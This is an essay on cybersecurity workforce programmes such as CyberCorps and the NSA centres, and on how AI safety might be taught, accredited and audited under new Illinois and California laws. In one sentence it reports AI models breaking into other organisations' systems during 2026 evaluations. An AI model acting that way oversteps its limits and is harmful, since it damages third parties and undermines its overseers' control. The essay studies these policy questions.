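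One role, Defensive Cybersecurity, is for people who analyse data from security tools to reduce risks. *NICE Framework v2.2.0*, a guide to the current version, lists 43 tasks, 124 knowledge statements and 38 skills for this role. For example, if a laptop starts sending large files to an unfamiliar address at three in the morning, the analyst's task is to decide whether this is an attack. This requires knowledge of normal network traffic and the skill to search the logs for the program sending the files.

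A list of tasks doesn't show how well someone has to do them. The NSA therefore asks universities to write "competency statements" with five parts. For the laptop, a statement might look like this (the details are illustrative):

| Part | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Who does it? | A final-year student who has taken a networks course |
| Behaviour | What do they do? | Find the source of suspicious traffic |
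| Context | With what resources? | A day of recorded traffic and standard search tools |
| Degree | How well? | Identify the right laptop within an hour, without accusing any other |
| Employability | With what professional skills? | Explain the finding to a manager in half a page |

A lecturer could turn this directly into an exam, and an employer could use it as a work test.

The university has to name the three work roles that best match its degree, but its competency statements need to use only five to ten tasks from those roles. If each role had 43 tasks, that would be about 4 to 8 percent of the total. The knowledge units cover far more material, but a degree's match to a role doesn't mean that a graduate has practised most of that role's tasks.

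### Uneven quality and ageing checklists

In an approved bachelor's degree, 14 of the 22 units are optional, so two approved degrees can differ a great deal. A university can also choose between a technical and a non-technical core, so a technical degree and a management degree may have little in common beyond the three foundational units. An employer therefore has to read the list of courses to find out what a graduate studied.

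There is little evidence on how good the centres are. The National Academy of Public Administration, which reviewed CyberCorps some years ago, recommended more hands-on teaching and the use of performance indicators. It made some similar recommendations about the centres, according to FEDweek, a news service for federal employees. The current rules require labs and make departments assess whether students have met the programme's goals. But each department chooses both the goals and the assessments, so one with low standards could report excellent results. There doesn't seem to be a public comparison of graduates from different centres, so it is hard to say how much they differ.

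The rules also make courses harder to update. A university may revise an approved course, but the course must still match its original knowledge units. To drop a unit, the university has to get a second programme approved before it changes the first. This protects students from departments that would remove difficult material after certification, but it also gives busy departments a reason to keep teaching outdated topics. New applicants must have taught for three years before they apply, so a degree in a new subject will always wait years for approval.

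The NSA and NIST have tried to keep their lists up to date. The NSA reviews its requirements every year. NIST now publishes the lists of tasks and skills separately from the document that explains the framework, so it can revise them without rewriting the whole standard. NIST's *NICE Framework Components v2.2.0* (2026) includes a work role with 35 newly written statements. But every revision means more work for departments that have matched their courses to the previous version. A similar framework for AI safety would probably need revising even more often.

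### How CyberCorps works

The government set up CyberCorps in 2000, and the first 31 students started the following year. *Cybersecurity Workforce* (2022), an audit for Congress by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes how it works. A university applies to the National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for the programme. If the university wins an award, a member of its staff chooses the students and guides them through their studies, an internship and a job search.

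Each scholarship covers tuition and fees for up to three years. In 2022 it also paid undergraduates $25,000 a year and graduate students $34,000 a year for living expenses, plus $6,000 for costs such as travel, a laptop and professional certificates. After graduating, the scholar has 18 months to find an approved government post and must then work for as long as the scholarship lasted, or for a year if that is longer. A scholar who doesn't find a post in time may have to repay everything.

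The debt can be large. If tuition costs $30,000 a year, a two-year master's student will have received $140,000.

By January 2022 the NSF had awarded about $621 million for 4,707 scholarships, or roughly $132,000 each. Congress provided about $55 million a year between 2016 and 2021. A recent award to the University of West Florida provides slightly less per scholar, with $1.74 million for 16 scholars, or about $109,000 each, according to *UWF Center for Cybersecurity and AI Receives Dollar 1.74M NSF Award* in Business News This Week.

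The NSF reported that 73 percent of all CyberCorps scholars had started an approved job. This figure probably understates the program's placement rate, because the total seems to include people who were still studying. An NSF official told a House committee that placement for the 2013 and 2014 graduating classes had come close to the goal of 100 percent, according to FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report*.

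The NSA had hired 678 scholars by October 2021, nearly twice as many as the Navy, the next largest employer. Of all scholars placed, 64 percent went to federal executive agencies, below the 70 percent minimum the law now sets. Another 24 percent went to national laboratories and federally funded research centres, and the auditors were still checking whether the law allowed that.

The GAO found that the agencies running CyberCorps fully met 13 of 19 legal requirements and partly met the other six. One of the six was to report how long scholars stay in their first jobs. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's personnel agency, had surveyed scholars to find out, but only 32 to 50 percent replied. So after two decades, the NSF knew how many scholars had entered government but couldn't tell Congress how many had stayed and how many had left for industry after a few years of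 service.

The goal of placing every student may also affect who gets a scholarship, since a professor judged on placement has a reason to avoid students who might be hard to place. CSET, which studied the universities in the programme, suggested using other measures in addition to placement, and supporting more doctoral students and people from community colleges.

### Scholars without government jobs

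CyberCorps had trouble placing students almost from the start. The NSF held a workshop on the problem in August 2003, and its *Federal Cyber Service* (2003) records the recommendations. In 2022, the GAO found that the NSF still had no strategy for dealing with risks to the programme, so the auditors listed 14 risks and challenges themselves. Some concerned the difficulty of finding jobs that met the service requirement.

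In 2025 the Trump administration cut the federal workforce. From February, agencies including NASA and the Department of Health and Human Services withdrew job offers to scholars, according to Route Fifty's *CyberCorps talent pipeline buckles under Trump hiring freezes* (2025). Organisers cancelled the annual career fair in Washington. About 250 scholars jointly sought help from lawyers and Congress. One graduate student at Indiana University already owed more than $100,000 from undergraduate study and faced owing another $150,000.

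The scholars had few options. Only 116,912 people joined the federal government in 2025, 55.6 percent fewer than the year before, according to Pew figures in *New Hiring Initiatives Target Early-Career Talent*. State and local jobs were scarce too. Working for a government contractor didn't count towards the service requirement, even if the job was to protect a government network. A doctorate would only postpone the deadline. In July 2025, programme staff emailed scholars, advising them to "get creative".

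That November, OPM said it would pursue a "mass deferment" of the deadlines once the government shutdown ended, but it did not say how long the deferment would last, according to Nextgov/FCW's *OPM to pursue ‘mass deferment’ of deadlines for CyberCorps students* (2025). Without an extension, someone who graduated in May 2025 would have until November 2026 to find a post. CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, has since advertised internships for current scholars starting in May 2026, but an internship of about 12 weeks won't clear a graduate's debt.

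The administration also proposed cutting CyberCorps's budget by 65 percent for fiscal 2026, according to CyberScoop's *Cyber scholarship-for-service students say government has pulled rug on them*. It is unclear how much Congress provided, but the programme has survived as CyberAICorps, which adds AI to the cybersecurity scholarships. The NSF announced the first CyberAICorps awards in July 2026, and MeriTalk's *NSF Announces First CyberAICorps Scholarship for Service Awards* lists 14 universities. Their students will learn to use AI to detect attacks and to build AI systems that can withstand them, so some graduates should have the security skills that AI companies advertise for.

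The new scholars still have to work for a government organisation for at least as long as their scholarship lasts. Students at two of the 14 universities, the University of Central Florida and the New Jersey Institute of Technology, had told Route Fifty about cancelled plans and looming debt. Students there may reasonably hesitate to sign up. A former White House official also worried that professors would stop nominating their best students.

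Some scholars suggested that the government should offer a scholarship only if a job is waiting. That would be fair, but agencies can't easily predict their vacancies three years ahead. It would be more practical to cancel the debt of anyone who applies for a reasonable number of approved posts and isn't hired. The government controls how many people it hires, so it should bear the cost of a hiring freeze. Any government that creates similar scholarships for AI safety should decide what happens to graduates who can't find a post before it signs up students.

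### Half a million vacancies and no first job

CyberScoop cites an estimate of 500,000 open cybersecurity jobs in the United States. All the students awarded CyberCorps scholarships in the programme's first two decades would fill less than 1 percent of them. Henry Young of the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, told CyberScoop that the programme was probably working, "but not really at the scale of the challenge".

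Scholars with specialist degrees could struggle to find work in such a market partly because their contract excluded most employers. But beginners without that restriction also face heavy competition. In July 2026, the Pentagon stopped taking applications for a cybersecurity apprenticeship early because it had received more than 15,000 (Graham, 2026, *Pentagon closes cyber apprenticeship applications early after receiving over 15,000*). The department said it would open more places within weeks.

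There can be half a million vacancies and still be 15,000 applications for one scheme, because some of the vacancies are for experienced people. A company won't hire a new graduate to lead its response to a serious attack. As in AI safety, the shortage of experienced staff can also reduce the number of junior jobs, because nobody is free to supervise beginners.

Training more beginners does nothing about this problem unless someone also pays for their first year or two of supervised work, as an apprenticeship does, or a CyberCorps job when one is available. Designating another hundred universities would mostly add to the number of beginners waiting for that work.

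### Degrees, certificates and competitions

Employers need some way to choose between so many applicants. No published study seems to have compared how well degrees, professional certificates and competition results predict job performance, so the argument for each depends mainly on what it tests.

An approved degree shows someone has passed compulsory courses on a known list of topics and done some lab work. It is the broadest of the three, but the university marks its own students. CyberCorps's placement record is weak evidence for the degrees, because professors picked the students and agencies had a particular reason to recruit them.

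A professional certificate usually requires passing an exam set by an outside body. Everyone sits a similar exam, which makes applicants from different universities easier to compare. A certificate is also quicker to earn than a degree, so it suits people changing careers. But an exam made up of short questions may reward memory more than judgement. CyberCorps lets scholars spend part of their allowance on certificates, presumably because its managers think a degree alone is not always enough.

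In a typical defence competition, a team keeps a network running while experts attack it. This tests skills that are hard to assess in a written exam, such as deciding what to fix first. However, teams are scored as a whole, so a weak member can go unnoticed. As with fellowships, entrants may also do well later simply because they were already keen. The NSA asks universities to show that staff support such events, but doesn't ask how well their teams do.

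A practical test based on a real task, like the one with the laptop, would avoid several of these problems, and an employer could give it to every applicant on a shortlist. An internship is better because the employer sees the person work for months. CyberCorps requires one, and agencies can process scholars' security clearances while they are still studying. But a student who makes a good impression depends on the people who saw the work. In 2025, mentors and managers of CyberCorps interns lost their jobs or accepted offers to leave the government, which probably left those students with fewer people there to recommend them.

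## Curriculum standards, accreditation and auditor qualifications for AI

No government agency seems to approve AI safety degrees the way the NSA approves cybersecurity degrees. Professional societies publish advice on computing degrees, and accreditors review departments that request it, but the main American standards don't treat AI safety as a separate subject. New state laws may do more to create demand for specialists, because from 2028 the largest AI developers must hire an independent auditor every year.

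### Curriculum guidelines

The best-known curriculum guidelines are *Computer Science Curricula 2023* (CS2023), from ACM and IEEE-CS, the main professional societies for computing, and AAAI, the main one for AI. Universities around the world use the guidelines, but Eaton and Epstein's *Artificial Intelligence in the CS2023 Undergraduate Computer Science Curriculum* describes them as recommendations, and a department that ignores them faces no penalty.

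CS2023 divides computer science into 17 knowledge areas. CS Core topics are those every graduate must know, and the societies kept them to a minimum, according to the executive summary. KA Core topics are for departments that want to teach an area in depth. AI has about 12 hours of CS Core, roughly a quarter of an ordinary American course, and the area on society, ethics and the profession has about 18. The AI area has a unit on applications and societal impact, which includes topics such as fairness, trust and human oversight, but it has no unit on safety. A department could therefore follow CS2023 closely without teaching anyone to test a model for dangerous behaviour.

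Amruth Kumar, who co-chaired CS2023, wanted to make ethics "unavoidable" in computer science (Hurley, 2024). Curriculum guidelines are a slow way to make a new subject unavoidable, because the societies revise them only about once a decade. *Communications of the ACM* reported that work on CS2023 began in 2021 with a survey of 427 academics and 865 people in industry. ChatGPT came out the following year. At the usual pace, the next edition will appear around 2033.

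### What accreditors require

ABET's criteria matter more than CS2023 to the departments they cover, because a department that doesn't meet them can lose its accreditation. But a university can open an AI major without applying to ABET.

ABET's *Criteria for Accrediting Computing Programs* (2025) requires every accredited computing degree to cover security, privacy and the effects of computing on society. Graduates must also be able to make "informed judgments in computing practice based on legal and ethical principles". Departments choose which courses cover these topics.

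ABET will probably soon have separate criteria for AI degrees. CSAB (2026), the society that leads the drafting of ABET's computing criteria, announced that ABET's computing commission had approved a set in July 2026. A final vote was due on 6 November, and if it passed, the criteria would take effect in autumn 2027. The draft that ABET published for comment in October 2025 requires at least 42 credits of AI coursework, nine credits of mathematics and statistics, and a major project. Its seven fundamental topics include "Ethics and responsible AI" but not safety.

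Most departments could easily meet the credit requirement. The draft counts programming, data structures and algorithms as AI coursework, and the average major that Muzny and colleagues examined already had about 47 credits of AI and other computer science. The ethics requirement could change programs more, since most of those majors had no compulsory AI ethics course. However, ABET would only require departments to cover the topic, not to offer a course on it, so a lecture or two on biased data might be enough.

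ABET is much more specific about cybersecurity. Students on accredited cybersecurity degrees must apply "adversarial thinking" and "systems thinking" and study eight kinds of security, from software to human behaviour. Red-teaming and hazard analysis need the same two ways of thinking, so ABET could reuse some of this wording in its AI criteria.

| Standard | Who must follow it | Closest content to AI safety | Status |
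|---|---|---|---|
| CS2023 | Nobody | Ethics and the societal impact of AI | Published |
| ABET's general computing criteria | Accredited computing degrees | Security, social impact, ethical judgement | In force |
| ABET's AI criteria | Accredited AI degrees | "Ethics and responsible AI" | Final vote due November 2026 |
| ABET's proposed change to the general criteria | Accredited computing degrees | Responsible use of AI | No decision before autumn 2027 |

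The last proposal comes from a separate announcement by CSAB (2026). It may have little to do with safety, because a department could teach "responsible use" by telling students when to trust a coding assistant.

In Britain, BCS, the professional body for computing, accredits degrees and expects them to cover legal, social, ethical and professional issues. Accreditation is voluntary there too. Caitlin Bentley, a lecturer in AI education at King's College London, described British accreditation and curriculum changes as "painfully slow" in Times Higher Education's *Funding challenges mean UK ‘risks falling behind’ on AI education* (2025). Universities have opened courses much faster, with the number offering undergraduate AI rising from 47 to 120 in a year, according to figures from the admissions service Ucas in the same article.

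EU law sets minimum training for a few professions, such as doctors and architects, but not for AI engineers. China's education ministry has more direct control, since it approves new majors and publishes national standards for them. It is unclear how much safety teaching those standards require in AI degrees.

### The Illinois audits

On 6 July 2026, Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315). It made Illinois the first US state to require independent audits of large AI developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026). The audits start in 2028 and apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

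Each of these companies must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. Every year, an outside auditor judges whether the company has substantially complied with the law, including the requirement to follow its own framework.

Lawyers and academics differ on how much technical judgement the audit takes. Cooley (2026), a law firm, expects auditors to verify that a company's safeguards actually work. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) describes the audit as "relatively modest", because it checks whether a company kept its promises and not whether those promises were good enough. The required contents of the audit report fit the second reading better, since they mostly cover compliance, deviations from the law and the company's internal controls.

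Even compliance auditors need some knowledge of AI safety. Suppose a company promises in its framework that an outside team will test each new model's ability to carry out cyberattacks before release. An accountant could confirm that the test took place before the release and that the results reached someone with the power to delay it. But if the outside team only reran the company's prompts with a few words changed, the auditor would need to understand evaluations to realise that the test added little.

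Illinois SB 315 sets few qualifications for auditors. The main one, quoted in NetChoice's *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026), is "demonstrated competence to perform the audit". This includes experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models (the most advanced ones). The test applies to the audit firm, so individual auditors don't need a particular degree or certificate. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and a lead auditor must sign the report.

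### California's register of auditors

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two more laws in September 2026. SB 813 sets out how independent organisations can assess AI systems for compliance with state law, CIO Dive reported. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors. From January 2029, only auditors on the register may sell or conduct audits of a company's AI controls for compliance with California law.

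Under AB 1405, reproduced by CalMatters (*AB 1405*, 2026), an audit firm must make sure that the people it assigns "collectively possess the knowledge, skills, and abilities" for the job, including any specialised expertise. A team could therefore combine an accountant, a security engineer and an evaluator. Auditors must list any relevant certificates they hold, but they don't need to hold any. The register must carry a notice that registration is not an endorsement by the state.

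| | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|
| Requires AI developers to have an audit | Yes, every year if they are large enough | No |
| Starts | January 2028 | January 2029 |
| Competence | The firm must demonstrate it | The team must have it between them |
| Compulsory qualification | None | None |
| Independence | No financial interest in either direction | No conflicting interest, and no auditing one's own work |

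California will treat licensed accountants as meeting its rules on competence and independence if they follow their own profession's standards. Those standards also require competence, but they were not written with frontier AI in mind. An accountancy licence is therefore the nearest thing to a recognised qualification in either law, although it does not show whether someone can judge an AI evaluation.

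ISACA, a professional body for IT auditors, introduced a certificate in AI auditing in 2025 for people who already hold an auditing qualification. Neither state requires it. California's agency can adopt further standards of competence, so it could eventually require a certificate or a practical test.

### Who will do the audits?

Few organisations look ready to audit AI developers. Latham & Watkins expects few candidates at first, because financial auditors may lack expertise in AI safety, while safety researchers may lack auditing experience or independence. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, argue that the law describes "a profession that does not exist". They also say that many specialist evaluation organisations have research relationships with the companies they would audit, which they believe the law forbids. That reading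 may be too broad, since the law bans financial interests and some research relationships involve no money. The two writers also co-founded an AI assurance company, so they have a stake in the new profession.

NetChoice, a technology trade association, argued before the bill passed that companies could not comply with it because there were no auditing standards for frontier AI safety and nobody certified the auditors. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights replied that companies and auditors have until 2028 to prepare and that the law will encourage people to develop the expertise. This reply is more persuasive about the number of auditors than about their quality. Paid work attracts people, but a firm can win a contract long before anyone agrees on what a good audit looks like.

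The number of specialists needed may be small. If ten companies qualify and each audit takes three safety specialists, the law creates auditing work for at most 30 people, and fewer if some audit several companies. That number could grow. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections that about 30 models will pass the computing threshold by 2027 and over 200 by 2030, compared with a handful in 2026. But one company can own many models, so the number of audits will rise more slowly. Developers will probably hire more people than auditors will, because they need staff to record every test and decision for auditors to check.

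New degrees can't supply the first auditors, because the audits begin in 2028 and a student who starts a four-year degree in autumn 2027 will graduate in 2031. Universities could help sooner by offering a short certificate that teaches accountants how AI evaluations fail and teaches evaluators how to collect evidence and document an audit.

### How AI compares with the older fields

Safety specialists are easier to train in a field that has an agreed body of knowledge, a record of investigated accidents, a stable technology, and an outside organization with power over degrees or employers. AI does not fully meet any of these conditions.

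Experts agree on part of the body of knowledge for AI safety. Chemical engineers had enough agreed knowledge for a safety course by about 1980. AI lecturers can use ARENA's exercises, recorded lectures from Harvard and Stanford, and the free STPA handbook. Few experts would dispute that students should understand distribution shift, badly specified rewards and how little it proves when a test finds no problems. There is much less agreement on what a whole degree should contain, or on how likely people are to lose control of AI systems. Auditors are worse off than lecturers, because Illinois requires them to follow "generally accepted" standards, and even supporters of the law don't claim that any exist for frontier AI safety.

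Outsiders have investigated few of the many AI accidents thoroughly enough for lecturers to teach from them. The federal investigation of the Uber crash in Arizona is a good case for a class. When models broke into other organisations' systems during evaluations in 2026, much of the public information came from the AI companies. Illinois will require developers to report critical incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 if someone is in imminent danger. But an agency can receive a report without investigating it, and LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) notes that the law exempts some information from freedom of information requests. Lecturers may therefore never see the details they need to teach these incidents.

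Outside bodies have limited power over AI degrees and AI companies. ABET can refuse to accredit a degree, but universities can offer it without accreditation. Illinois can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The larger fine would be 0.6 percent of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million, and an even smaller share for the biggest developers. By contrast, the nuclear regulator can shut a reactor and decide who may operate one. The Illinois audits may put more pressure on companies through publicity than through fines, because developers must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

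AI is far from a stable technology. Large language models overtook the symbolic AI that King's and Imperial chose for their doctoral centre, and AI took over much of junior researchers' coding between MATS's two rounds of interviews.

Older fields didn't always wait for their technology to stabilize. Oak Ridge opened its reactor school seven years before the first full-scale American nuclear power plant started up, and the Air Force required safety analysis for the Minuteman missile while engineers were still developing it. Rapid change is therefore a poor reason to delay training people, but a better reason to avoid long lists of compulsory topics, because departments find it hard to remove a topic once their approval depends on it.

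Contract requirements like MIL-STD-882 suit AI best for now. A government that buys an AI system can demand a hazard analysis before anyone agrees on a curriculum, although it needs staff who can recognise a bad analysis. A temporary central school like Oak Ridge's would also suit a field with so few teachers.

An industry academy like the nuclear one would be harder to set up among competing AI companies. Approving university centres, as the NSA does, would be premature while nobody agrees on what they should teach. Accreditors could add a short clause like the one ABET adopted for chemical engineering after the T2 explosion, but it is uncertain how much that clause achieved.

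### Should AI degrees have to teach safety?

The best reason to require safety teaching in AI degrees now is that voluntary teaching spreads slowly. In chemical engineering, most departments surveyed in 2006 still had no required process safety course, although ready-made teaching material had been available for 14 years. AI degrees are also new, and a department can add safety more easily while it is still designing its courses than after its lecturers have come to rely on every available teaching hour.

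Supporters can also point to how long accreditation takes. ABET made CSAB the lead society for AI degrees in October 2024, so the new criteria will have taken three years to come into force. Adding a safety clause would probably take at least two more years. If ABET's computing commission approved a draft in July 2027, a year of public comment would delay the final vote until autumn 2028, and the clause would apply from autumn 2029. ABET can leave six years between full reviews, so a department that passed in 2028–29 might not have to show any safety teaching until 2034–35, by which time many thousands of people will have graduated from AI degrees without it.

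Opponents of a requirement can cite the same delay as a reason to wait. A clause drafted in 2027 would still govern courses in the mid-2030s, when much of what seems important now may be obsolete. A draft from 2019 might have required students to study small changes to images that fool a classifier, and would probably have left out agents that can break into other computers.

There is also little evidence that requiring universities to teach safety leads graduates to build safer systems. A university that must teach the subject before it can find a competent lecturer may assign it to whoever is available. Chemical engineering departments still struggle to find suitable safety teachers.

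ABET's computer science criteria require some full-time staff to have a doctorate in the subject, but its draft AI criteria have no such rule. Departments could therefore hire practitioners without doctorates, such as experienced evaluators, to teach the safety part of an accredited AI degree.

The arguments for waiting are strong against a compulsory course with a detailed syllabus, but much weaker against a short requirement that departments could meet within existing courses, because the basic statistics of testing won't go out of date. Departments also don't have to wait for ABET, since the draft wouldn't stop them from using a hazard analysis to cover "Ethics and responsible AI".

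### Requiring an ability instead of a topic

A safety requirement would stay relevant longer if it described what graduates must be able to do. A requirement to study jailbreaks could look dated within five years, but a requirement that graduates be able to plan an evaluation and explain how much its results prove would have made sense for image classifiers in 2016 and still does for agents.

ABET already states part of its criteria as abilities. Its draft criteria for AI degrees require "an ability to" apply AI methods to complex problems. A safety clause could add the ability to write a hazard analysis for a stated use of an AI system and to plan an evaluation of the system.

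For instance, a department could give each final-year student half a day and a description of a chatbot that books hospital appointments. In a good hazard analysis, the student might identify that the chatbot could cancel an appointment when the patient had only asked how to cancel it. The student could then require the chatbot to ask for confirmation before cancelling, plan a varied set of test conversations to check that it always does, and use the rule of three to estimate an upper limit on the failure rate if no test fails. The examiner would then ask the student a few questions in person.

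Abilities are harder to mark than knowledge, and a vaguely worded requirement can be almost meaningless. For example, ABET already requires that students be able to make "informed judgments", but a department could test this with a single easy essay. Departments also set and mark the work themselves, as they do at the NSA's centres.

British universities reduce this problem by having academics from other universities, called external examiners, check the marking. An AI safety examiner could read 20 hazard analyses a year from each of ten departments, which would take about 67 hours at 20 minutes per analysis. Seven or eight examiners would be enough for the 73 American AI majors that Muzny and colleagues found in April 2026.
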